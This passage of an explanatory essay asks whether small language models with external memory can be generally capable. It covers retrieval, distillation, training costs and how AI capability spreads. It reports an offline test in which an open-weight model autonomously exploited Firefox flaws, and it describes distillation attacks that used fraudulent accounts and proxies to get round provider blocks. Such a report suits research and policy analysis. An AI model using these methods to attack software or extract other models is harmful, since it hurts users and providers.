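| Zhao and colleagues: 382 million parameters plus a database | Llama 2, 7 billion | Accuracy of biographies: 31.9 v 34.0 | About level with an ordinary model of its own size |
| Feldman and colleagues: 360 million plus a text store | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | SimpleQA Verified: 21.7 v 2.1; TriviaQA: 36.9 v 45.1 | About level with an ordinary model of its own size |
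| Pouransari and colleagues: 160 million plus 18 million fetched | Ordinary model, 410 million | Specific knowledge: 40.3 v 40.9 | Common knowledge: 48.7 v 52.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues: 26.7 billion, including a 5.7-billion table | Model of equal size and compute | TriviaQA: 50.7 v 48.8 | Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH): 55.9 v 50.9 |

The comparison with Llama 2 slightly favors the small model, which was trained only on Wikipedia and tested on writing biographies. Pouransari and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their small model was trained on twice as much text as the 410-million-parameter one, so by the earlier formula the two used similar training compute. The small model nearly matched the larger one on specific facts but not on common knowledge, which suggests that a network needs to store the knowledge it uses all the time in its permanent parameters.

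So systems can fetch many of the facts that a larger model would store. It is harder to tell how much of a large model's size those facts take up. Cheng and colleagues varied the share of inactive parameters (those a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for a given token) assigned to a lookup table. The model did best with 20% to 25% in the table, but even with about 60% it did as well as a model with no table. A simple lookup could therefore replace more than half of these parameters without making the model worse. But the table stores associations with short phrases, which include a lot of ordinary language as well as facts, and the best mix still left most of the inactive parameters in the experts.

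### Whether skill survives without facts

The Engram model improved more on some reasoning tests than on factual ones, which fits Karpathy's suspicion that memorizing takes up capacity a network could use for reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary network uses its early layers to recognize familiar phrases. One network took about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. With Engram's table, the representations at layer 5 resembled those at around layer 12 of the ordinary model, leaving more layers for harder work.

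When the researchers switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This is good evidence that a network can separate stored facts from the ability to use a text. It is weaker evidence about problem solving, because the model had never trained without its table and the researchers considered the results for more complex tasks too noisy to rely on.

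Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, removed facts from a finished model with half a billion parameters. The model could no longer recall which countries certain cities were in, but it still answered correctly whenever the prompt contained the information. It also began writing out more steps on maths problems. But the researchers removed only 15 facts and describe the change in its maths as suggestive.

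Some small models also reason well without having learned much. VibeThinker-3B is strong at olympiad maths and much weaker on science questions that require knowledge. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact recurrent language model that did well on maths tests after training on only 40 billion different tokens, few of them from sources chosen for their knowledge. The paper proposes combining such a model with an outside store, but its developers haven't done so yet. Maths is the easiest subject to reason about with little knowledge, since a few rules cover so many problems. Nobody has shown that such a model can reason equally well about law, medicine or other people.

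### Goedecke's doubts

The software engineer Sean Goedecke likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts that it will work. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, he points out that people learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and only later apply them more widely. He suggests that a model that lost those examples might lose the techniques too.

One reply is that a learner may need examples while learning but not afterwards. Most adults can do long division without remembering any of the sums they practised on. Karpathy's plan allows for this. He expects developers to distil the core from a much better model, and the core could learn from many examples without storing them.

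Another reply is to store the techniques outside the model as well. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, split a collection of worked solutions into 32 million short procedures, each labelled with the kind of subproblem it solves. At the start of its reasoning, a model writes a search query describing the basic problem it faces. The system then inserts a matching procedure into the reasoning, and the model continues. With several attempts at each problem, this improved results in maths, science and coding by an average of 19.5% over the same models without retrieval, and by 8.9% over a method that used the same number of attempts. Retrieving ordinary documents often helped reasoning models very little, or made their results worse.

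This shows that a model can look up know-how as well as facts. But the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and could already reason, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do without any learned techniques. A model would still need enough skill to recognize which procedure applied and carry it out.

Goedecke also worries that reasoning may require broad concepts that don't fit in a small model. He cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had recognizable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such abstractions, removing trivia won't be enough to make a small model reason like a large one.

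This worry is reasonable, but the observation describes small models that had to use some of their capacity for trivia. A concept like "animal" is also useful in so many situations that it is one of the last things a developer would want to remove. The objection is stronger for the thousands of less common concepts that experts use, such as "moral hazard" in economics. A core could look up the definition, but reading a definition is usually not enough to understand a concept well enough to reason with it.

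Finally, Goedecke doubts that small models are useful. They are already better than GPT-3.5, which people once said would be transformative if it ran on a phone, but he finds that they are still mostly toys because larger models give much better results. Outside memory may not close this gap, since large models can use it too. A small model can still be generally capable even if a larger one is better.

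### A question with three linked facts

Suppose someone asks, "Which river runs past the city where the director of *Jaws* was born?" A core that knows none of the answers has to make three searches:

1. Who directed *Jaws*? Steven Spielberg.
2. Where was Steven Spielberg born? Cincinnati.
3. Which river runs past Cincinnati? The Ohio.

The core needs the result of each search before it can make the next one. A single search for passages that resemble the whole question would probably return articles about *Jaws*, which are unlikely to mention the Ohio River. Small errors add up, as in other long tasks. If each of the three searches has an independent 90% chance of giving the right fact, the core will get all three right only 73% of the time.

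Models can combine facts fairly easily once the facts are in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave large open-weight models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron questions that required combining facts, without letting them write out any reasoning. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names, the models combined up to three correctly at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall real facts from their parameters, they combined two correctly only 37% to 64% of the time, even though each model had already answered every separate question correctly. So storing facts internally is not much of an advantage if the model can't combine them.

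Written reasoning lets a model recall facts one at a time, but *Omanic* (2026) found that it doesn't make up for facts the model doesn't know. An agent that searches can look up missing facts, though it still makes many mistakes. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), an agent that kept a list of the facts it had found, with their sources, correctly answered 61.6% of questions that required two linked facts, 60.5% of those that required three and 49.9% of those that required four.

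### Searching for what you don't suspect

It is obvious what to look up first for the film question, but not for many other problems. Suppose a patient has a bad cough and keeps a parrot. A doctor who knows that parrots can carry a lung infection will ask about pets. Someone who has never heard of this might search for causes of coughs and never mention the bird. *You Cannot Offload Understanding* similarly argues that when an experienced researcher and a student see the same unexpected result, the researcher can consider explanations that would never occur to the student, because prior knowledge determines which possibilities a person can entertain.

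A system doesn't always have to decide what to search for. Engram checks its table at every token, and Pouransari and colleagues' system chooses its memory blocks automatically from the question. If the patient's notes mention a parrot, an automatic search might bring up the infection. But these methods find material that resembles the text, so they can't prompt the doctor to ask about pets if the notes don't mention any.

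A model may fail to search the store even when the right fact is there. Forcing Feldman and colleagues' model to search before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. On one test of facts about obscure people and things, most of its errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and fewer came from not searching. It rarely misused the right fact after retrieving it.

Karpathy's basic curriculum is probably the best reply. A core could store the fact that birds can transmit diseases without storing the names, symptoms and treatments, just as a good general practitioner knows when to consult a specialist. This kind of shallow knowledge takes up much less space than the details. But it has to cover nearly every subject, and nobody knows how many parameters that would take, which may determine whether a billion is enough.

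### How much time lookups take

Memory attached to the network adds little delay. Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, and it slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 3%. The system can calculate the addresses as soon as it has the tokens, so it fetches the parameters while the first layer is still running. Pouransari and colleagues' memory blocks added about 5% to the time taken to generate 40 tokens.

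Searching for facts is slower than remembering them, especially when each search depends on the last. If a web search takes one second, a thousand searches in sequence take about 17 minutes. That delay hardly matters in a job that takes a person a week, but it would be a serious problem in a conversation, or for a model that explores many lines of thought and has to look something up in each. Storing the text on the same computer would shorten the delay, as would keeping recently used facts in the prompt.

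### Counting the memory

The small networks in these comparisons are only parts of larger systems. Pouransari and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model draws on a memory bank of 4.6 billion parameters, so the complete system has more than 11 times as many parameters as the 410-million-parameter model it nearly matches. If a system like this were generally capable, it could refute a claim that general intelligence requires a certain amount of inference compute or a certain number of parameters in use at once. It would not refute a claim that general intelligence requires a certain total number of parameters if the memory brought the system's total above that number.

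When the memory is text, the system has few parameters however they are counted, so anyone defending a minimum size would have to define it by total stored information. By that measure, the system can be much smaller or much larger than a trillion-parameter model, depending on the store. Pouransari and colleagues' Wikipedia store takes up 21 gigabytes. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter brings the total to 27 gigabytes, about a seventy-fifth of the size of a trillion-parameter model at the same precision. Their store of web text is 35 times the size of the trillion-parameter model.

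The store may have to count toward the system's size, because the core might not be generally capable without it. We don't count a library as part of the reader's brain, but a person without a library is still generally capable. Researchers could disconnect the store and see whether the core could still learn an unfamiliar job from a short explanation. If it could, it would be reasonable to count only the core.

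## Large models to discover abilities, small models to run them

Karpathy expects developers to distil a cognitive core from a much better model, so they might still need a large model to build one that is cheap to run. He explained why in a July 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Ordinary training text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts, and a model that learns from it memorizes both. Karpathy concluded that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need large models to rewrite the text into better training material. Each model would help write the data for the next, until someone had a "perfect training set". Karpathy thought that even GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, would be strong by 2024 standards if it learned from such a set, although it might not remember all of its chemistry. GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion parameters,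 according to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*.

### What a teacher adds

The ordinary loss counts only the probability of the correct next token, but in distillation the student can learn from every probability the teacher gives. In its simplest form, the loss for one token is:

distillation loss = −Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum covers every token a in the vocabulary, where p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Developers sometimes mix in the ordinary loss, or flatten both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more.

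Suppose the text reads "She poured a cup of tea", and the teacher predicts the last word with 50% on "tea", 40% on "coffee" and 10% on "sand". One student gives the same probabilities. Another gives 50% to "tea", 10% to "coffee" and 40% to "sand". Both have an ordinary loss of 0.69, because that loss depends only on the probability given to "tea", the word in the text. Their distillation losses are 0.94 and 1.36, so the second student learns from this one sentence that "coffee" is more likely here than "sand". Ordinary training would eventually teach it the same thing, after enough sentences about coffee.

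Often the student model trains only on the teacher's text, as the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 did. Worked solutions still carry far more information than bare answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is at most 10 bits. The maths solutions in DeepSeek's training set averaged about 6,100 tokens. If each token held a tenth of a bit that the student couldn't already predict, a solution would carry about 600 bits, including information about the method.

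Reinforcement learning gives the student even less information. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the student succeeds 1% of the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a way to combine the two methods. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token. The scores show where the student went wrong. The student also gets feedback on mistakes the teacher would never make, which it can't learn to recover from by copying perfect solutions.

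The company then ran an experiment that separates the effect of a teacher's size from that of its experience. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70, and the company estimates that the method used 50 to 100 times less compute in total. The teacher was no larger than the student, but it had already done a long search, so the student could skip the strategies that hadn't worked.

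Teachers can also help by choosing the training problems. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its first reasoning models, started with about 700,000 maths problems and kept 38,000. Mistral Large 2 tried each problem 16 times, and the team dropped those it never solved or nearly always solved. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest by reinforcement learning, then used it to grade the whole original collection again. If most of its attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the official one, they assumed the official answer was wrong and dropped the problem. Mistral Large 2 was several times larger than this second model but a worse grader, because it would have rejected many hard problems as unsolvable. Xu and colleagues also used stronger models to solve, label and filter problems for VibeThinker-3B.

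### Pruning and lottery tickets

Researchers have known for decades that trained networks contain unnecessary parameters. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues deleted some from a digit-reading network. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, an image-recognition network, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. But networks that were small from the start usually learned less well than networks pruned to the same size.

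In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT proposed an explanation, which they called the lottery ticket hypothesis. Their procedure was:

1. Give a large network random starting values, and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the connections whose parameters ended up closest to zero.
4. Return the remaining parameters to their saved starting values.
5. Train what is left.

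By repeating this cycle, they found subnetworks with 10% to 20% of the original parameters, and sometimes fewer, that learned at least as fast as the full network and became as accurate. The same subnetworks did worse with new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a few connections had started with lucky values. A network with N connections contains 2ᴺ possible subnetworks, so doubling the connections squares the number of subnetworks that could have lucky starting values.

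This fits Gwern's suggestion that a big network is a collection of smaller candidate solutions. But Frankle and Carbin had to train the big network to find the winning ticket, so the small one could save computation only afterwards. Methods that choose the connections before training have generally done worse. The hypothesis also has limits. In larger networks, researchers had to reset the parameters to values from early in training, instead of the original random ones, to get good results. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that when pruning removes whole groups of connections, the smaller network often does just as well from a fresh random start. These experiments mostly used image-recognition networks much smaller than today's models, so the results are only suggestive about language models.

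Extra parameters make training easier in other ways too. Training is less likely to get stuck at a point where no small change helps, and a larger network learns more from each token. By Besiroglu and colleagues' values, the 3-billion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 2.09. A 15-billion-parameter model should reach the same loss after about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 7.5% of the training compute, but it would take five times as much compute to run.

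In reinforcement learning, a stronger model also succeeds more often by chance. If a 7-billion-parameter model solves a problem once in a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, its first success takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations on average. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and succeeds once in ten such attempts needs about 7 × 10¹⁵, nearly 20,000 times fewer. The small model can then be trained on the larger model's solution.

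### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* is the most careful study of whether a "student" model learns better from a "teacher" model than from text alone. Researchers at Apple and Oxford trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the probabilities the teachers assigned to possible next tokens, and the researchers compared them with models of the same size trained on the text in the ordinary way.

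With a modest amount of text or compute, the distilled students predicted new text better than students trained the ordinary way. Ordinary training always caught up given enough of either, but it needed more for larger students. The fitted law also implies that both methods approach the same loss as data becomes unlimited. This counts against the possibility, raised earlier, that a good teacher could take a small model below the scaling law's floor.

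The teacher's size affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text. A student with too little capacity or training eventually did worse as its teacher improved. Some students outperformed their teachers.

The study also counts the cost of the teacher. With the approximations used earlier, the total for one student is:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

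Here S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The first part is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to produce probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher has three times as many parameters as the student, running it on the student's text takes as much compute as training the student. When the researchers included all three parts, ordinary training always produced a better student than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

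So for predicting text, a teacher lets a student learn with less training what it could have learned from text alone, and someone else has usually trained the teacher already. This may not hold for reasoning, because web text contains many ordinary sentences from which a student can learn about tea and coffee, but very few 6,000-token solutions to olympiad problems that include the false starts.

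### Reinforcement learning and distillation on the same base

The best-known comparison for reasoning comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and distilled R1 into another. The distilled copy did much better on every test, and DeepSeek-AI concluded that smaller models relying on reinforcement learning alone might need enormous compute and still not match distilled ones. *Magistral* contradicted this five months later with a 24-billion-parameter model.

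| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-AI, 32 billion: reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-AI, 32 billion: distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Mistral AI, 24 billion: reinforcement learning | 65.8 | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| Mistral AI, 24 billion: distillation | 65.4 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| Mistral AI, 24 billion: both | 70.7 | 68.2 | 55.8 |

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites both reports as evidence that distillation is a "necessary ingredient" of strong small models. It gives average scores of 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-AI's experiment, and 60.71 and 58.91 in Mistral AI's. But the Mistral averages count each AIME twice, once for single attempts and once for a vote among 64 attempts. Without the votes, which the DeepSeek averages leave out, Mistral AI's gap is only 0.4 points, far too small to make distillation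 necessary at 24 billion parameters. The two companies used different base models and training problems, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

Distillation still seems to need much less compute and data once a teacher exists. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says Alibaba made six of its Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distilling two larger ones. In one of the report's comparisons, reproduced by Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to raise a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%. Having a teacher grade the student's own solutions raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used 920 problems, with solutions by R1, to improve the same 32-billion-parameter base that DeepSeek-AI had used. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko (2026) reports that the method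 needed 6.7 to 12 times fewer samples than recent reinforcement learning methods, and that a student with 7 billion parameters matched its 32-billion-parameter teacher on visual reasoning.

Distillation and reinforcement learning may also differ in what they can teach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave 7-billion-parameter models many attempts at each problem. The distilled model solved problems that its base model could not, while reinforcement learning mostly made the base model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. If that holds generally, a small model training alone may never find some problem-solving methods that it could easily learn from a teacher. But the teacher's ability doesn't always limit the student's. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with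 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles.

### What one small model cost

DeepSeek published many of the figures needed for a full account of its 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. Training made two or three passes over 804,745 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled 4.3 billion. By the usual formula, that took 3.6 to 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

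The teacher took far more compute to train. DeepSeek-AI built R1 on its V3 base model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. Training V3 therefore took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 7,000 times the compute of the student's last stage of training. Turning V3 into R1 and producing the examples took another 147,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek-AI values at $294,000. Even if the chips ran at full speed, that is only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

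That ratio of 7,000 is misleading, though, because it leaves out the compute used to train the student's base model. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters. With that included, the student used roughly a fifth as much training compute as its teacher.

| Cost | Amount | Who pays | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
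| Trial runs and failed methods | Undisclosed | DeepSeek-AI | Once |
| Training the V3 base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-AI | Once, for every model built on V3 |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 142,000 GPU hours | DeepSeek-AI | Once |
| Producing the examples | 5,000 GPU hours | DeepSeek-AI | Once, for all six students |
| Training the student's base | About 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Alibaba | Once, for every model built on it |
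| Training the student on the examples | 3.6 to 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | DeepSeek-AI | Once per student |
| Running the student | 14 billion operations per token | The user | Every time |

The cost in the first row could be large. DeepSeek-AI tried its ideas on a model with about 30 billion parameters before moving to the full-size one, but doesn't report what that work cost. It also tried training a reward model to grade each step of a solution, which proved hard to do reliably. Anyone who copies the successful recipe can skip these experiments. Split among the six students, the $294,000 comes to $49,000 each, and every additional student lowers that share.

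### Doing without the large model

Researchers could recreate the 7-billion-parameter student from its base model and the 800,000 examples, even if no large model still existed. This is possible only because the examples record what a large model found, so nobody needs the large model again.

A harder test is to remove the examples too and leave only the training recipe. DeepSeek-AI's early attempts at this kind of training, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, failed. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. But the company later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before there were any reasoning models whose solutions it could have copied. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. So a model of this size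 can develop long reasoning without a reasoning teacher, though it scored less than half as high as the distilled student, which had the advantage of a newer base model.

None of these experiments removes large models entirely. Magistral's problems had been filtered with Mistral Large 2, and a modern base model may have trained on text generated by larger models. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* reports that reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to about 35% on AIME 2024, but Alibaba had already distilled that model from larger ones.

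The historical claim is therefore well supported in a limited form: developers did use large models to make the best small ones, and this saved a great deal of compute. The evidence does not show that they had to. A finished network is a list of numbers, which would work equally well if found another way. Even random guessing could produce it, given an absurd amount of time, so the claim that discovery requires a large model is only worth arguing about if it means that no other method is practical.

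Raz's parity problem shows that finding an answer can take more memory than storing it, and evolution's search for the human brain used far more computation than any one brain does. Neither fact establishes how large a language model has to be to discover good reasoning. There is also better evidence for a minimum amount of compute than for a minimum model size. Search takes a lot of compute, but a developer could divide it among many small models that share what they find, and Thinking Machines' experiment shows that a teacher needn't be larger than its student.

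A fair trial would give two teams the same compute budget, perhaps 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a little more than the total used to train R1 and its 7-billion-parameter student. Both would start with text from before 2020, so that almost none of it came from language models, and both would have to deliver a 7-billion-parameter model. One team could train models of any size, and the other could never exceed 10 billion parameters. If the second team's model was about as good, large models would have been convenient but not necessary. If it was much worse after several serious attempts, Karpathy's remark would describe a requirement of current methods.

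## What each claim implies for the spread of AI

A small group could keep control of a system that needs a data centre, but probably not of one that fits on a laptop. Who ends up with general capability therefore depends on which claims about the need for scale are true, and on whether scale is needed to discover a system or to run it. There are good measurements of how quickly the abilities of the leading models reach everyone else, though nobody can yet measure how general capability itself would spread.

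### How far other models trail the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card to match the best models of any size. The card's memory has to hold the model's parameters, a working record of the text so far and some supporting software. An Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, has room for about 40 billion parameters if they are compressed to about 4 bits each and the text is 8,000 tokens long. Epoch fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models that fit on such a card and another to the scores of the best models overall. The models that fit on the card trailed by an average of 6.3 months on a combined index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

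Small open models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Many of these models also have well over 10 billion parameters, so they aren't small as defined earlier. The 8,000-token limit is also tight for a reasoning model. At 20,000 tokens, the working record takes up 15 GiB instead of 6.6 GiB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

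In a second study, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models of any size lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model that scored highest on its capabilities index and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The gap was six months on a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older model's. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. This was higher than the score of GPT-5.1, released the previous November, but not that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released five days after GPT-5.1.

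The true gap is probably larger, according to Epoch AI, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the gap is not simply closing, since it nearly disappeared in 2024 but reopened in 2025.

Even with a lag, open-weight models can be capable of serious harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, attacked the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws those fixes repaired. It compromised six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help, although the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

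### The price of a fixed score

Using AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. On average, the price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 75-fold a year when a score had just been reached for the first time, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

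Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test but only 3.2-fold on another. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that prices can also fall because companies accept losses to win customers.

Even if a closed model is cheap to use, its developer can raise the price, refuse a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

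### Why the leaders can stay ahead

The same progress that helps latecomers also helps the leaders. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had made a more general version of this argument about training. They describe a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

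performance = f_a(f_h(dollars spent on training compute))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves with better chips, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Progress in either has what the paper calls an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less, and a performance effect, because a given budget buys more performance.

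Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, and chip prices stay the same. After two years, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $28 million, so more people could reach the old frontier. But a company with $1 billion to spend could train a model that would previously have cost $36 billion, which would move the frontier.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how long a poorer developer takes to match a richer one:

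years behind = log(leader's budget / follower's budget) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

With a sixfold yearly gain, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.3 years behind, and one with a thousandth is 3.9 years behind. This assumes everyone knows the same methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders keep many improvements secret, and that they have increased their spending faster than anyone else, so the real delay could be longer. It could be much shorter if a follower is able to download, steal or copy the leader's model instead of training one.

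The leaders' advantage also shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so it hardly matters who has the best one. But in financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model may win almost every time. General capability has no obvious point where improvement stops being useful, and when a small developer builds a generally capable model, the largest developers will probably have a better one.

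### More hardware, more copies

Even if everyone had the same model, they couldn't all run it on the same scale:

number of copies = hardware owned / hardware needed per copy

If a better design cuts the hardware needed to run each copy to a tenth, someone with one graphics card can run ten copies instead of one, and a company with a million cards can run ten million. Lower hardware requirements therefore give everyone access, but the company can still run a million times as many copies as the person with one card.

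*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of fast-memory shipments to estimate how many agents could run at once on the AI chips produced over the next two years. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions with today's most capable models, and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run. If those 1.9 billion agents never stopped, they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

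Most of this hardware is in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China has received about 10%. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The number of models matters most for work that can be divided, such as testing millions of possible drugs or searching all of a country's software for flaws. It matters much less for a single attack like the one on Firefox, which took only one model and $1,000.

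### Distillation by competitors

A competitor can learn from a model without having its weights, by buying access and training a student model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of use.

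In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

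Sixteen million exchanges was certainly enough to be useful, since it is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. But it could not have replaced ordinary pretraining. Even 10 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used for V3, so these companies still needed a lot of their own compute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The accusers also have an interest in how large that contribution appears, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government wants to keep its lead.

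Distillation is hard to prevent without also turning away customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but not stop people from buying other users' conversations with a model. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

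### Four cases

If general capability takes a great deal of compute both to discover and to run, only a few companies and governments could develop and run it, and everyone else could use it only as their customers. How long this lasted would depend on why so much compute was necessary. If only today's methods needed it, better algorithms would reduce the cost, and a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget might catch up in about four years. If every possible method needed it, only cheaper chips would help. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in cost takes 20 years.

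All four kinds of control would work fairly well in this case. Data centres are easy to find, and a country without enough chips could neither train the system nor run many copies. A thief would need hardware as well as the file. But this holds only if "large" means much larger than today's biggest open-weight models. A compressed version of Mistral's trillion-parameter model runs on four data-centre chips, which thousands of organisations could afford.

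Karpathy and Gwern expect general intelligence to be **large to discover but small to run**, and distilled models already fit this pattern for narrow skills such as olympiad maths. Once a small general intelligence existed, anyone with its file could run it. The delay before others had it would depend on policy and luck. It could be zero if the first developer released the file, or months if rivals had to distil the model through public access.

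Security would matter most here and would be difficult. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter in 8 minutes, compared with about 44 hours for a trillion-parameter one. A leak could not be undone, and selling access would also be risky because it would let others make their own copy. Compute thresholds would cover whoever discovered the system but not the people who copied it, and export controls would mainly limit how many copies a country could run.

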